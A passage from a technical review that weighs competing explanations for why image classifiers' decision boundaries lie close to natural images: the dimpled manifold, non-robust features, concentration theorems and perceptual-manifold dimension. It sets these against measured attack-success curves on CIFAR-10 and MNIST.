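| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

When the codimension is low, adversarial changes clearly tend to point off the manifold. At codimension 500, random changes are even closer to perpendicular to it than adversarial ones, because almost every direction leads off the manifold. Near-perpendicular changes are therefore weak evidence for any of the geometric accounts in real images, where the codimension is in the thousands.

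*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) tests the account's premise on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The study sampled inputs that CLIP matched to phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom". By one measure of dimension, which counts the directions over which a set of points spreads its variance, these inputs had more than 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. So the inputs that CLIP accepts as bedrooms extend in nearly every direction off the manifold. A string of gibberish gave much the same result, which suggests that the figure reflects how CLIP divides up the input space in general. The figure also doesn't show how close the boundary lies to natural images, since a classifier with a faraway boundary could have regions of equally high dimension.

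### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel, proposes that training moves the boundary towards the data manifold.

Suppose all natural images lie on a horizontal sheet, with pictures of cats and guacamole scattered across it. Before training, the network's boundary is a second sheet at a random height and angle. The network labels everything above the boundary "cat" and everything below it "guacamole". Where the boundary starts above the images, the network labels them all "guacamole", so training only has to pull the boundary down at the cats. Where it starts below the images, the network labels them all "cat", so training only has to push the boundary up at the guacamole pictures. Both corrections move the boundary towards the images.

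Shamir and colleagues call this the clinging phase. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, the boundary forms shallow dents that pass just under the cats and just over the guacamoles. The dents can stay shallow because the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction, so a small gap is enough for a confident label. An attacker needs only a short vertical step to cross the boundary. The step looks like noise because it is unrelated to the direction from cats to guacamole.

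If all the dents were equally deep, every image would be about equally far from the boundary, and attack success would jump from near zero to near 100% once the attack budget reached that depth. The model does not specify how much the depths vary, so it predicts a small typical distance but not how attack success rises with the budget.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in two small examples, a line of points in two dimensions and a flat sheet in three. The boundary moved close to the data within a few epochs (passes through the training data), then bent gently to fit the labels. They could not draw the boundary of a ResNet50 network trained on CIFAR-10, so they tracked its average distance from the test images. This distance fell quickly during the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further.

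They expected this pattern, but it is indirect evidence. The average distance was already small before training, which they attribute to the high dimension of the input space (some theorems make a similar claim for every classifier). The average also doesn't measure the boundary's shape, so a boundary without dimples could produce the same graph. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) develops theory around the dimple idea but still calls it a hypothesis.

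### Separating on-manifold and off-manifold changes

To test whether attacks leave the manifold, researchers need to know where it lies near each image, and for real photographs they have to estimate this with a generative model. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used a VAE-GAN, a network that learns to turn short codes into realistic images. They confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. They also found adversarial examples on it, which are much like ordinary test errors that someone has deliberately searched for. Robustness to these on-manifold examples was clearly related to how well a network generalised to new images.

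Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders, which compress an image to k numbers and then reconstruct it. They altered each number slightly to get k directions that span the estimated manifold near the reconstruction. This let them split any change to an image into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it.

Some of the on-manifold parts were visibly meaningful. When an attack changed an image's classification from 8 to 2, the on-manifold part began to open the loops of the 8. When another changed an image's classification from plane to ship, the on-manifold part tinted the grass blue, like the sea. The off-manifold parts looked like noise.

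They also ran attacks restricted to each kind of change. Off-manifold attacks needed changes only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted attacks did, while on-manifold attacks needed changes several times longer. The table shows these results next to √(n/k), where n is the dimension of the input space. This is the expected ratio of a random change's length to the length of its on-manifold part.

| Dataset | Expected for a random direction, √(n/k) | Adversarial change, relative to its on-manifold part | On-manifold attack distance, relative to an unrestricted attack |
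|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Shamir and colleagues take the long on-manifold distances as support for their model. But the square-root law of Fawzi and colleagues predicts that on-manifold distances will be longer by a factor of √(n/k) even for a flat boundary with no special relation to the manifold, because the attacker may use only k of the n dimensions. The measured ratios are smaller than that on MNIST and ImageNet. They are larger only on CIFAR-10, where the on-manifold distance is probably an overestimate. The search there moved in steps of length 1.2 and the average distance was 1.87, so it could easily have overshot the boundary.

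The on-manifold part of a change also accounted for 8%, 4% and 2% of its effect on the network's output for the three datasets. A network equally sensitive in all directions would give k/n, or about 2%, 4% and 2%, so the measurements fit such a network about as well as they fit the dimpled manifold model.

All of these numbers depend on the autoencoder, whose designers chose a k of 16 for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate for ImageNet is 43, and with that k the expected ratio for a random direction would be 59 instead of 6.5. The designers also trained each CIFAR-10 and ImageNet autoencoder on only two classes of images.

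The estimated manifold doesn't pass through the images. On average, a CIFAR-10 image was 7.88 from its reconstruction in L2 distance, while an adversarial change was about 0.3 long. For ImageNet, the figures were 38.8 and about 0.15. The paper also lists mean squared errors. If these are averages per pixel value, they imply smaller gaps of about 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 3.9 for ImageNet, which are still longer than the adversarial changes. Shamir and colleagues assumed that the manifold has the same orientation at the image as at its reconstruction. If it bends in between, they misjudged how much of each change lies along the manifold.

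Even with a perfectly known manifold, the split can mislead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, call the error rate under attack at a budget ε the adversarial risk, and define two restricted versions of it. In-manifold risk counts only changes that end on the manifold, and normal risk counts only changes perpendicular to it. If ε is small compared with how sharply the manifold bends, then

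adversarial risk(ε) ≤ ordinary error + normal risk(ε) + in-manifold risk(2ε) + nearby-normal risk(ε).

The last term covers inputs that are safe from both restricted attacks but have a neighbour on the manifold that is vulnerable to a perpendicular change. This term can make up nearly all of the risk. In one of their examples, the manifold is a line of length 1 in a plane, and every point on it has the same label. The boundary runs high above the line except at n narrow dips, each 1/n² wide, where it drops to a height of ε/2. Changes along the line never alter the label, and perpendicular changes alter it only at the dips, which take up 1/n of the line. But when the dips are close together, an attacker can reach one diagonally from any point on the line. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, perpendicular changes succeed on 1% of points and unrestricted changes on all of them.

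If real boundaries have dimples of uneven depth, an experimenter who searches only perpendicular to the manifold at each image could miss a closer boundary point to one side. Zhang and colleagues prove that the extra term disappears when the normal risk is exactly zero. They checked their inequality only on circles and flat squares, where they knew the manifold exactly.

### Small changes that alter useful features

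In the geometric accounts, an adversarial change is a step into a region that has little to do with the classes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue instead that the change alters informative patterns in the image. These patterns, which they call non-robust features, occur in natural images and predict the label well, but people do not recognise them and a small change can reverse them. On this view, the boundary is close because the network uses evidence that consists of small differences in pixel values but is reliable on ordinary data.

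In their main experiment, they train a network on correctly labelled images and use it to turn each image into an adversarial example for another class. They then train a new network on only the altered images, each labelled with the class the attack aimed for. To a person, these images look mislabelled, with a cat labelled as guacamole, for example. Yet the new network labels many unaltered test images correctly. If the attack had merely exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real images.

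*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images. The researchers chose each target class at random, so the visible content of an image did not predict its new label, and they limited changes to 4/255 in the L-infinity norm. Networks trained on the altered images scored well above chance on all five original test sets. Accuracy was 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

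Shamir and colleagues reply with a geometric argument. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamoles. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε, just past the boundary, and relabels it "guacamole". It moves each guacamole up by 2ε and relabels it "cat". A new network trained on these images forms a boundary close to their new positions. The boundary has to pass above the displaced cats, which are now at height −2ε. If its dents are also ε deep, it runs at −ε there and, by the same reasoning, at +ε near the guacamoles. This matches the first network's boundary, so the new network labels the original cats and guacamoles correctly without having learned any feature that distinguishes them.

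The reply works only if the new dents are less than 2ε deep. If the boundary ran 3ε above the displaced cats, the original cats would lie below it and the network would label them "guacamole". Clinging keeps the dents shallow, so the reply is only as strong as the evidence for clinging in large networks. Shamir and colleagues suggest that their account and the features account may describe the same thing in different terms, with off-manifold directions corresponding to non-robust features. They don't claim to refute the features account.

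Other researchers dispute what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many of them respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are. If they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, a harder test than labelling images.

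### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Perhaps the most direct test would be to measure how much natural images vary along the directions that attacks use. If cats and guacamole differ along those directions, even slightly, the attack is altering a real feature. If images vary there but the variation is unrelated to their labels on new data, the boundary has tilted to fit noise. If images hardly vary there, the codimension account and the dimpled manifold model fit better. Tanay and Griffin came close to this test with their digit classifiers. At the regularisation strength with the lowest test error, the classifier used each direction roughly in proportion to how much the digits varied along it, and only the overfitted classifiers relied on low-variance directions. A comparable measurement on a deep network would need a good estimate of the manifold and would face the same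 difficulties as the autoencoders.

Moving the boundary away from the data should reduce accuracy on new images if the network depends on useful non-robust features, but should leave accuracy unchanged or improve it if the boundary is close because of overfitting. Mouton and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate on ordinary test images than ordinary networks. On the tissue slides, accuracy fell from 89% to 76%. This counts against overfitting as the main cause in those networks. It is consistent with both the features and dimples explanations, since Shamir and colleagues also expect accuracy to fall when the boundary has to bend more sharply around the training images.

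The non-robust features helped only on data like the training data. When Mouton and colleagues tested on tissue slides with added noise, blur and similar defects, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped to 25%, compared with 46% for the adversarially trained network.

If overfitting tilts the boundary, it should move closer to the data late in training, as the network fits the last images that are hard to classify. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Shamir and colleagues, the average distance fell in the first few epochs and then stopped falling, which favours the clinging explanation. But this is a single network, and a late change in a minority of images might not show in the average.

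Experiments that add dimensions without adding content give mixed results. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's networks became less robust when dimensions were added to the circles data. Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of dimensions by 51. The length of the change needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of the digits grew from 4.6 to 31, so the change per pixel stayed about the same. The two results are compatible because Tanay and Griffin added slight noise to every pixel, so their data varied in the new dimensions, while the circles data did not vary in the dimensions added to it. They also used a regularised linear classifier instead of a neural network.

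Adversarial examples may also differ in their causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which appear to be blind spots of one particular set of weights. Testing examples on several networks could help distinguish the two, because a change that alters a useful feature should fool other networks that learned the same feature, while a bug should fool mainly the network it came from. Many adversarial examples do transfer between networks with different structures and training data. Shamir and colleagues call this transfer the main problem their model leaves open, and hope that the common shape of the image manifold will help explain it.

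## Does high dimension alone force the boundary to be close?

The explanations so far all depend on how a network learns. Some theorems instead derive nearby errors from the geometry of high-dimensional space, for any classifier. These theorems are sound, but they assume the data is spread out in a particular way, and natural images don't seem to be. If the theorems did apply to photographs, no training method could keep the boundary far from the images, and attack success would saturate at a small budget for every filter.

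### Errors on a sphere

If we pick random points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions and call one direction north, the points' heights above the equator roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. In 500 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.045, so nearly all the points lie close to the equator, whichever direction we called north. This is an example of concentration of measure. A distribution is concentrated if any region that holds a small share of it, such as 1%, lies close to almost all the rest.

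Suppose a classifier mislabels only a cap around the north pole, covering 0.1% of the sphere. On an ordinary globe, the cap would end less than four degrees from the pole, and a random point would be about 1.3 radii away from it on average. In 500 dimensions, so little of the sphere lies near the pole that the cap must extend down to a height of 3.09/√500, or about 0.14 radii, above the equator to cover 0.1%. The 3.09 comes from the normal distribution, where 0.1% of values are more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. A typical point lies near the equator, so it is about 0.14 radii from an error.

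Spreading the errors differently would bring them closer still. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper better known as "Adversarial Spheres", start from the fact that a cap is the region of a given size that lies furthest from the other points on average. It follows that if a classifier mislabels a share μ of the sphere, the average L2 distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

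Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

Lowering the error rate increases this distance very slowly. In 500 dimensions, doubling it from 0.14 to 0.28 requires cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to about three in ten billion.

Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell this sphere from a larger one with the same centre and a radius of 1.3. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack that moved points only along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Distances varied little from point to point, so attack success on this data would jump from near zero to near 100% around a single budget. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, and each network's average distance was close to the maximum the theorem allows for its error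 rate.

The spheres have a codimension of only 1, and the altered points never left them, so directions off the manifold cannot explain these errors.

The theorem only applies to classifiers that make some errors, and high dimension doesn't oblige a classifier to make any. A boundary halfway between the spheres labels every point correctly. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid,

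α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z values are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It is perfect if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. With 50 million training points, the network found such a boundary. With one million, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the range, but the estimated error rate was still only about 10⁻²⁰. A random point has a little of its length along every axis, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards the axes where the coefficients are too large. When the researchers started training from a perfect boundary, errors appeared after 1,000 steps, because training kept raising the network's average confidence at the expense of a few directions.

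Concentration can even help a classifier. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost exactly √2, or 1.41, apart. Two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and one from each sphere about 1.64. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses these gaps to build a robust classifier for the spheres. It links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2, which joins the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated. A small shift in a new point does not change its links, except for a share of points that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. At such error rates Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) grows like √n, so the maximum distance in the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues no longer shrinks as the dimension grows.

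### Bounds for other kinds of data

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat images as points in a cube. Let U be the highest density of a class anywhere in the cube, relative to pure static, for which U = 1. If the classifier gives a class at most half of the cube, then a random image from the class is either mislabelled already or within L2 distance ε of another label, with probability at least

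1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For images of random static, this is 99.97% at ε = 1, regardless of the number of pixels. Two such images of CIFAR-10's size are about 22.6 apart, so a distance of 1 is tiny by comparison.

For photographs, U is enormous. Suppose a class consisted of images whose 3,072 pixel values were each random within one half of their range. These images would still look like noise, but U would be 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula would give no guarantee for ε below about 18.4. If images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the manifold with slight noise to make U finite, but with a codimension in the thousands, U would still be enormous.

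The formula is also weak in the L-infinity norm, where ε cannot usefully exceed 1. At ε = 8/255 it gives a negative number even for pure static. Shafahi and colleagues note that some regions of the cube nearly match the bound, so a better proof would not tighten it much.

For a safety filter with two labels, the theorem applies to whichever label covers half the cube or less. If the filter allows most static, that label is "harmful", the one an attacker wants to escape. A classifier that can answer "don't know" avoids the bound, but an attacker may then be able to push images into that answer.

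Shafahi and colleagues use enlarged digits to separate the effect of dimension from that of content. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST image with a b by b block of identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions by b² but leaves the content the same. They prove that every possible classifier is vulnerable at L2 distance ε on a given share of the original digits if and only if every possible classifier is vulnerable at bε on the same share of the enlarged ones. The L2 norm of each image also grows by a factor of b, so the distance relative to the size of the image is unchanged.

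With ordinary training, networks for enlarged digits were much easier to fool than networks for the originals. After adversarial training, however, the attack-success curves stretched as the theorem predicts, doubling in width each time the image's side length doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels. The extra vulnerability of the ordinarily trained networks therefore came from their training. The adversarially trained networks also went abruptly from robust to vulnerable around a critical attack budget.

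CIFAR-10 images and 56 by 56 images of digits have almost the same number of dimensions, 3,072 and 3,136, but networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool than networks for the digits, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs, which lowers U.

### Images from a smooth generator

Pixels may be the wrong thing to count. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a generator, a function that turns d random normal numbers into a picture. They also assume that it is smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving its input by a distance t moves the picture by at most L·t. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the share within distance η of another label is at least

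1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2L²).

At η = 2L this is 83%. Whether 2L is a small change depends on d. If we scale the pictures so that their typical length is about √d and set L = 1, then 2L is 2% of a picture's length when d = 10,000 and 30% when d = 43, the highest estimate for ImageNet by Pope and colleagues.

The bound holds even if the attacker may use only pictures that the generator can produce. Allowing directions off the manifold of these pictures need not bring the boundary much closer. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi show how to modify any classifier so that each input gets the label of the nearest picture the generator can produce. They prove that the modified classifier's boundary is at least half as far away in unrestricted directions as the original's is along the manifold. With this modification, high codimension reduces the distance to the boundary by at most a factor of two, provided that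 someone can find the nearest picture.

Their theory also offers an explanation for why the same change can fool different classifiers, a question Shamir and colleagues left open. If two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the pictures, and the classes are not too unequal in size, a single change of size η alters both classifiers' labels on at least the share of pictures given above, minus 2δ.

The bound was tested on generators with 100 input variables, trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using estimates of how smooth the generators were. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images have a neighbor with a different label, as a fraction of the typical image norm.

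| Dataset | Maximum for any classifier | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.00020 to 0.00023 | 0.0020 |
| SVHN | 0.36 | 0.0039 to 0.014 | – |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have boundaries over 400 times closer than the theorem requires. Some of that gap may come from the bound, because the smoothness estimate can be too conservative. The researchers also measured distance by changes to the generator's input, which needs no such estimate. By that measure, the maximum distance the theorem allows was only about two to six times the measured distance.

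Human vision is further evidence that high dimension alone does not make a close boundary inevitable. The theorem applies to any way of labelling images, including how people label them. If small changes rarely fool people, as *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) also argues, then natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many input dimensions.

### How natural images are spread

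These theorems have a common root. According to *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), they use forms of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and they need both a non-zero error rate and concentrated classes. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, generalise the inequality to data that vary more in some directions than in others. In L2, if σ is the standard deviation in the widest direction and a classifier mislabels a share α of the data, then the share within ε of an error is at least

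Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ).

With a 1% error rate, the formula puts half the data within 2.33σ of an error, regardless of the number of dimensions. The result of Gilmer and colleagues depends on dimension because all n directions on the unit sphere share the variation equally, which makes σ about 1/√n. If a few directions have most of the variation, σ can stay large however many pixels we add.

MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues drew a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, with 1% of the digits beyond it. The average L2 distance from a digit to that region was 6.59. Any theorem that covers every possible set of errors on MNIST therefore has to allow an average distance of 6.59 at a 1% error rate. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. When Gilmer and colleagues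 drew the boundary across a direction with little variation, the region beyond it held 0.01% of the digits and was 0.084 away on average. The two flat boundaries differ by the kind of tilt that Tanay and Griffin described.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general way to measure this from samples. They define h(α, ε) as the smallest share of the data that can lie within ε of a region holding at least a share α. A classifier with error rate α must therefore have an error rate of at least h(α, ε) under attacks of size up to ε. They search for the region that gives this minimum, and in most settings they found a large gap between the theoretical limit and the best defended networks.

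Prescott and colleagues improved the search by using half-spaces (all the points on one side of a flat boundary). For CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, they estimated the best possible robust accuracy at above 93%, compared with about 82% from the earlier method. At the same budget, the undefended network that Risse and colleagues attacked got every image wrong. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of vulnerability on the image datasets they tested.

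Their estimate shows only that a suitable error region exists. Learning a classifier whose errors fall there may be much harder, and the region may look nothing like the mistakes that real classifiers make. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore measures label uncertainty by how much people disagreed about each CIFAR-10 image, and considers only error regions with enough of it. This restriction can lower the limit but never raise it. The paper argues that the result is more accurate than an estimate from concentration alone.

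### The dimension of the inputs a network accepts

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli, places the high dimension in the classifier rather than in the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. They hypothesize that these sets fill so much of the input space that every image is close to all of them.

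Each sample from a perceptual manifold starts as an image of random static. The image is repeatedly adjusted to raise the network's probability for the class, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1, until that probability passes 0.9. The dimension of the samples is then estimated in two ways.

The participation ratio, which they also used for CLIP, depends on the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main directions of variation:

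(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a 20-dimensional manifold, the second neighbour is typically about 3.5% further away than the first, and this difference shrinks as the dimension grows. The method underestimates high dimensions, so its results there are lower bounds.

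An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy gave a participation ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, and a neighbour estimate of at least 500. For natural images of a single class, the two values were about 10 and 20. An ordinary ImageNet network gave a participation ratio of over 130,000, close to CLIP's.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Networks with higher robust accuracy at 8/255 tended to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250 and the neighbour estimate was about 150. The squared L2 distance between the starting static and the final sample rose as dimension fell, from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter and correlated closely with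 those from static. The trends on ImageNet were similar. The paper presents these relationships as plots, without correlation coefficients.

In a few cases the samples looked like real objects. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from classes with participation ratios between 80 and 140. Most other samples looked like noise.

### Does the dimension explain the distance?

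Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to show why dimension might matter. They treat the perceptual manifold as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a cube of D dimensions. If R is the root-mean-square length of its semi-axes, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, all of this difference remains. In the other d directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that distance.

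With D = 3,072 and semi-axes between 6 and 30, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one, or from 22 to 7 in ordinary L2 distance. At full dimension, the formula gives a squared distance of 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, while a direct calculation with uneven axes gives about 50.

A distance of 7 is more than twenty times the average adversarial change of about 0.3 that Shamir and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, and four times the largest L2 change that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. The model shows why a higher dimension might bring the boundary closer, but its distances are far too large to explain real attacks.

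The mismatch is greater for robust networks. With d = 250, the formula gives a distance of 21.7 to the ellipsoid. The network with 71% robust accuracy gets 29% of images wrong at 8/255, which allows an L2 change of at most 1.74. One reason is that an attacker doesn't have to reach a probability of 0.9 for a chosen class. Changing the label to any other class is enough, and that can happen at a probability well below 0.9.

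Once the ellipsoid is full-dimensional, the distance depends only on its size. With R = 10 the formula gives a distance of 12.6, and with R above 22.6 it gives zero. Strictly speaking, every non-empty perceptual manifold of this kind has full dimension, because a network's output changes continuously. If the network accepts one image with a probability above 0.9, it also accepts every image in a small enough ball around it. The measured differences between networks therefore reflect how evenly the samples spread, not how many dimensions the accepted region has.

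The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. A million images of pure static have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. If a tiny adjustment moves an image into the accepted region, the sample is still mostly static, and the ratio stays near 3,063 whatever the region's shape. If it takes a large adjustment, the samples share more of the patterns the network associates with the class, and the ratio falls. Dimension and distance from static would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

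The 0.9 threshold is also a problem because it may exclude most real cat images from a robust network's perceptual manifold for "cat". Robust networks typically give correctly labelled test images a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7, while ordinary networks often give them more than 0.95. Rescaling a network's outputs would also change which images pass the threshold without moving the decision boundary.

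Some networks are fairly robust even though their perceptual manifolds have a high dimension. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The frog value is almost as high as in the ordinary network, which has a robust accuracy of zero. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that robustness requires a dimension close to that of natural images, although Salvatore and colleagues could reply that 43% is still far from human performance.

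None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension. Adversarial training may push the boundary away and, as a side effect, make the samples look less like static. To find out whether dimension is a cause, researchers would need to reduce it directly, without adversarial training, and measure whether the boundary moved away from natural images.

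## How close is the boundary in ordinary image classifiers?

The theorems rely on assumptions about how natural images are distributed, but researchers can also measure boundary distances in a trained network directly. Paiton and colleagues did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs, ten from each class. They compared two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at a budget of 0.5. Both networks labelled all 100 photographs correctly before any attack.

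### The success curve

Like Szegedy and colleagues, the researchers searched for the shortest label-changing edit by minimising a weighted sum. For a photograph x and a change δ, the sum is

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖₂.

L is the network's loss, which grows as the correct label becomes less probable, and κ is the weight. Any wrong label counted as a success.

An appendix lists the networks' accuracy under attack at several L2 budgets. Without an attack, their accuracies are 95.25% and 90.83%. Dividing each attacked accuracy by the same network's accuracy without an attack, then subtracting the result from one, gives the share of initially correct photographs that the attack fooled.

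| L2 budget | Root-mean-square change per pixel value, in brightness steps | Standard network fooled | Adversarially trained network fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 46% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 98% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 100% | 28% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 9.2 | 100% | 97% |

Attack success against the standard network more than doubles between 0.1 and 0.25, by which point it is close to its maximum. About half the photographs lie within 0.11 of the boundary. The geometric theories predict this steep rise and early saturation.

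Attack success saturates later on the adversarially trained network than on the standard one. Fooling the adversarially trained network on 97% of the photographs takes a budget of 2, eight times the budget that fools the standard network on 98%. Success rises almost in a straight line up to a budget of 1, with no bend at the training budget of 0.5. Risse and colleagues found a bend near the training budget in two defended networks, but those were trained on images of digits and clothing.

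These distances are upper bounds, so a better attack could make the adversarially trained network's curve steeper, but the standard network's curve would still saturate early. The search shows no sign of being unusually weak. At a budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 65%, between the 58.9% and 70.3% that Scionis and colleagues report for two other defended CIFAR-10 networks.

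With a sample of only 100 photographs, the 46% could be off by ten percentage points either way. If 3% of all such photographs lay more than 0.5 from the standard network's boundary, a sample of that size would include none of them about one time in twenty.

Architecture made little difference. A larger network, a WideResNet-70-16, gave almost the same distances as the ResNet-50 after ordinary training and somewhat longer ones after adversarial training.

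The choice of images mattered much more. On 500 MNIST digits, the attack fooled a standard network 98% of the time at a budget of 2 and every time at 4. It fooled an adversarially trained network 30% and 99% of the time at the same budgets. The attack's success rate against the standard network again levels off, but on a 28 by 28 image a budget of 2 allows a change of 18 brightness steps per pixel. That is about sixteen times the change per pixel value that gave a 98% success rate on CIFAR-10, and a person could probably see it.

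### Fifty directions from each photograph

A boundary can be close in one direction or in many. Paiton and colleagues found the shortest change that moved a photograph across the boundary, then the shortest at right angles to that one, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on. They stopped at 50 directions, and found that many for every CIFAR-10 photograph. The table shows how often the boundary lay within a given budget along some of these directions.

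| Direction | Standard network, within 0.1 | Standard network, within 0.25 | Adversarially trained, within 1 | Adversarially trained, within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46% | 98% | 60% | 97% |
| Second | 34% | 95% | 40% | 94% |
| Fifth | 17% | 92% | 28% | 85% |
| Tenth | 12% | 89% | 19% | 81% |

An attacker who could not use the nine easiest directions would still fool the standard network on 89% of the photographs at a budget of 0.25.

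The 50 directions span a 50-dimensional subspace. To test the directions between them, the researchers drew 100 random directions within the subspace and followed each one until the label changed. They did the same in smaller subspaces. The average distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they added dimensions, with most of the growth coming from the first few. For one photograph, the average distance in the full subspace was only 0.093. They conclude that within a large subspace the boundary is only slightly further away than at its closest point.

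A single flat boundary could not produce this pattern. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so any direction perpendicular to that route runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for each photograph, so one flat boundary per wrong label could account for at most nine perpendicular directions.

An imperfect search could weaken this argument, because if the first direction slightly misses the shortest route, later directions can still include part of that route. But a flat boundary can be equally far away in ten perpendicular directions only if the shortest distance to it is less than a third of that distance. The random directions are also hard to explain with one flat boundary. In 50 dimensions, half of them would lead away from it, and along the rest it would typically be ten times the shortest distance away.

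The evidence on random directions has a serious gap. Paiton and colleagues counted a direction only if it reached the boundary before any pixel value went below 0 or above 1. This excluded up to 60% of the directions for the standard network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. Some of these directions may have been excluded after a tiny step, because a black pixel cannot get any darker. In others, the boundary may be much further away than in the directions counted. The averages therefore describe only the directions in which a valid image reaches the boundary.

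The finding is also weaker for MNIST. At a budget of 2, the attack succeeded on 98% of digits along the first direction but on only 15% along the fifth. For more than 95% of digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. In six-dimensional subspaces for the standard network, 90% of random directions left the allowed pixel range before they reached the boundary. Most pixels in a digit are close to pure black or white, which leaves little room to change them. So far, only the CIFAR-10 results give good support for a large subspace of nearby boundary.

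### Pockets and random noise

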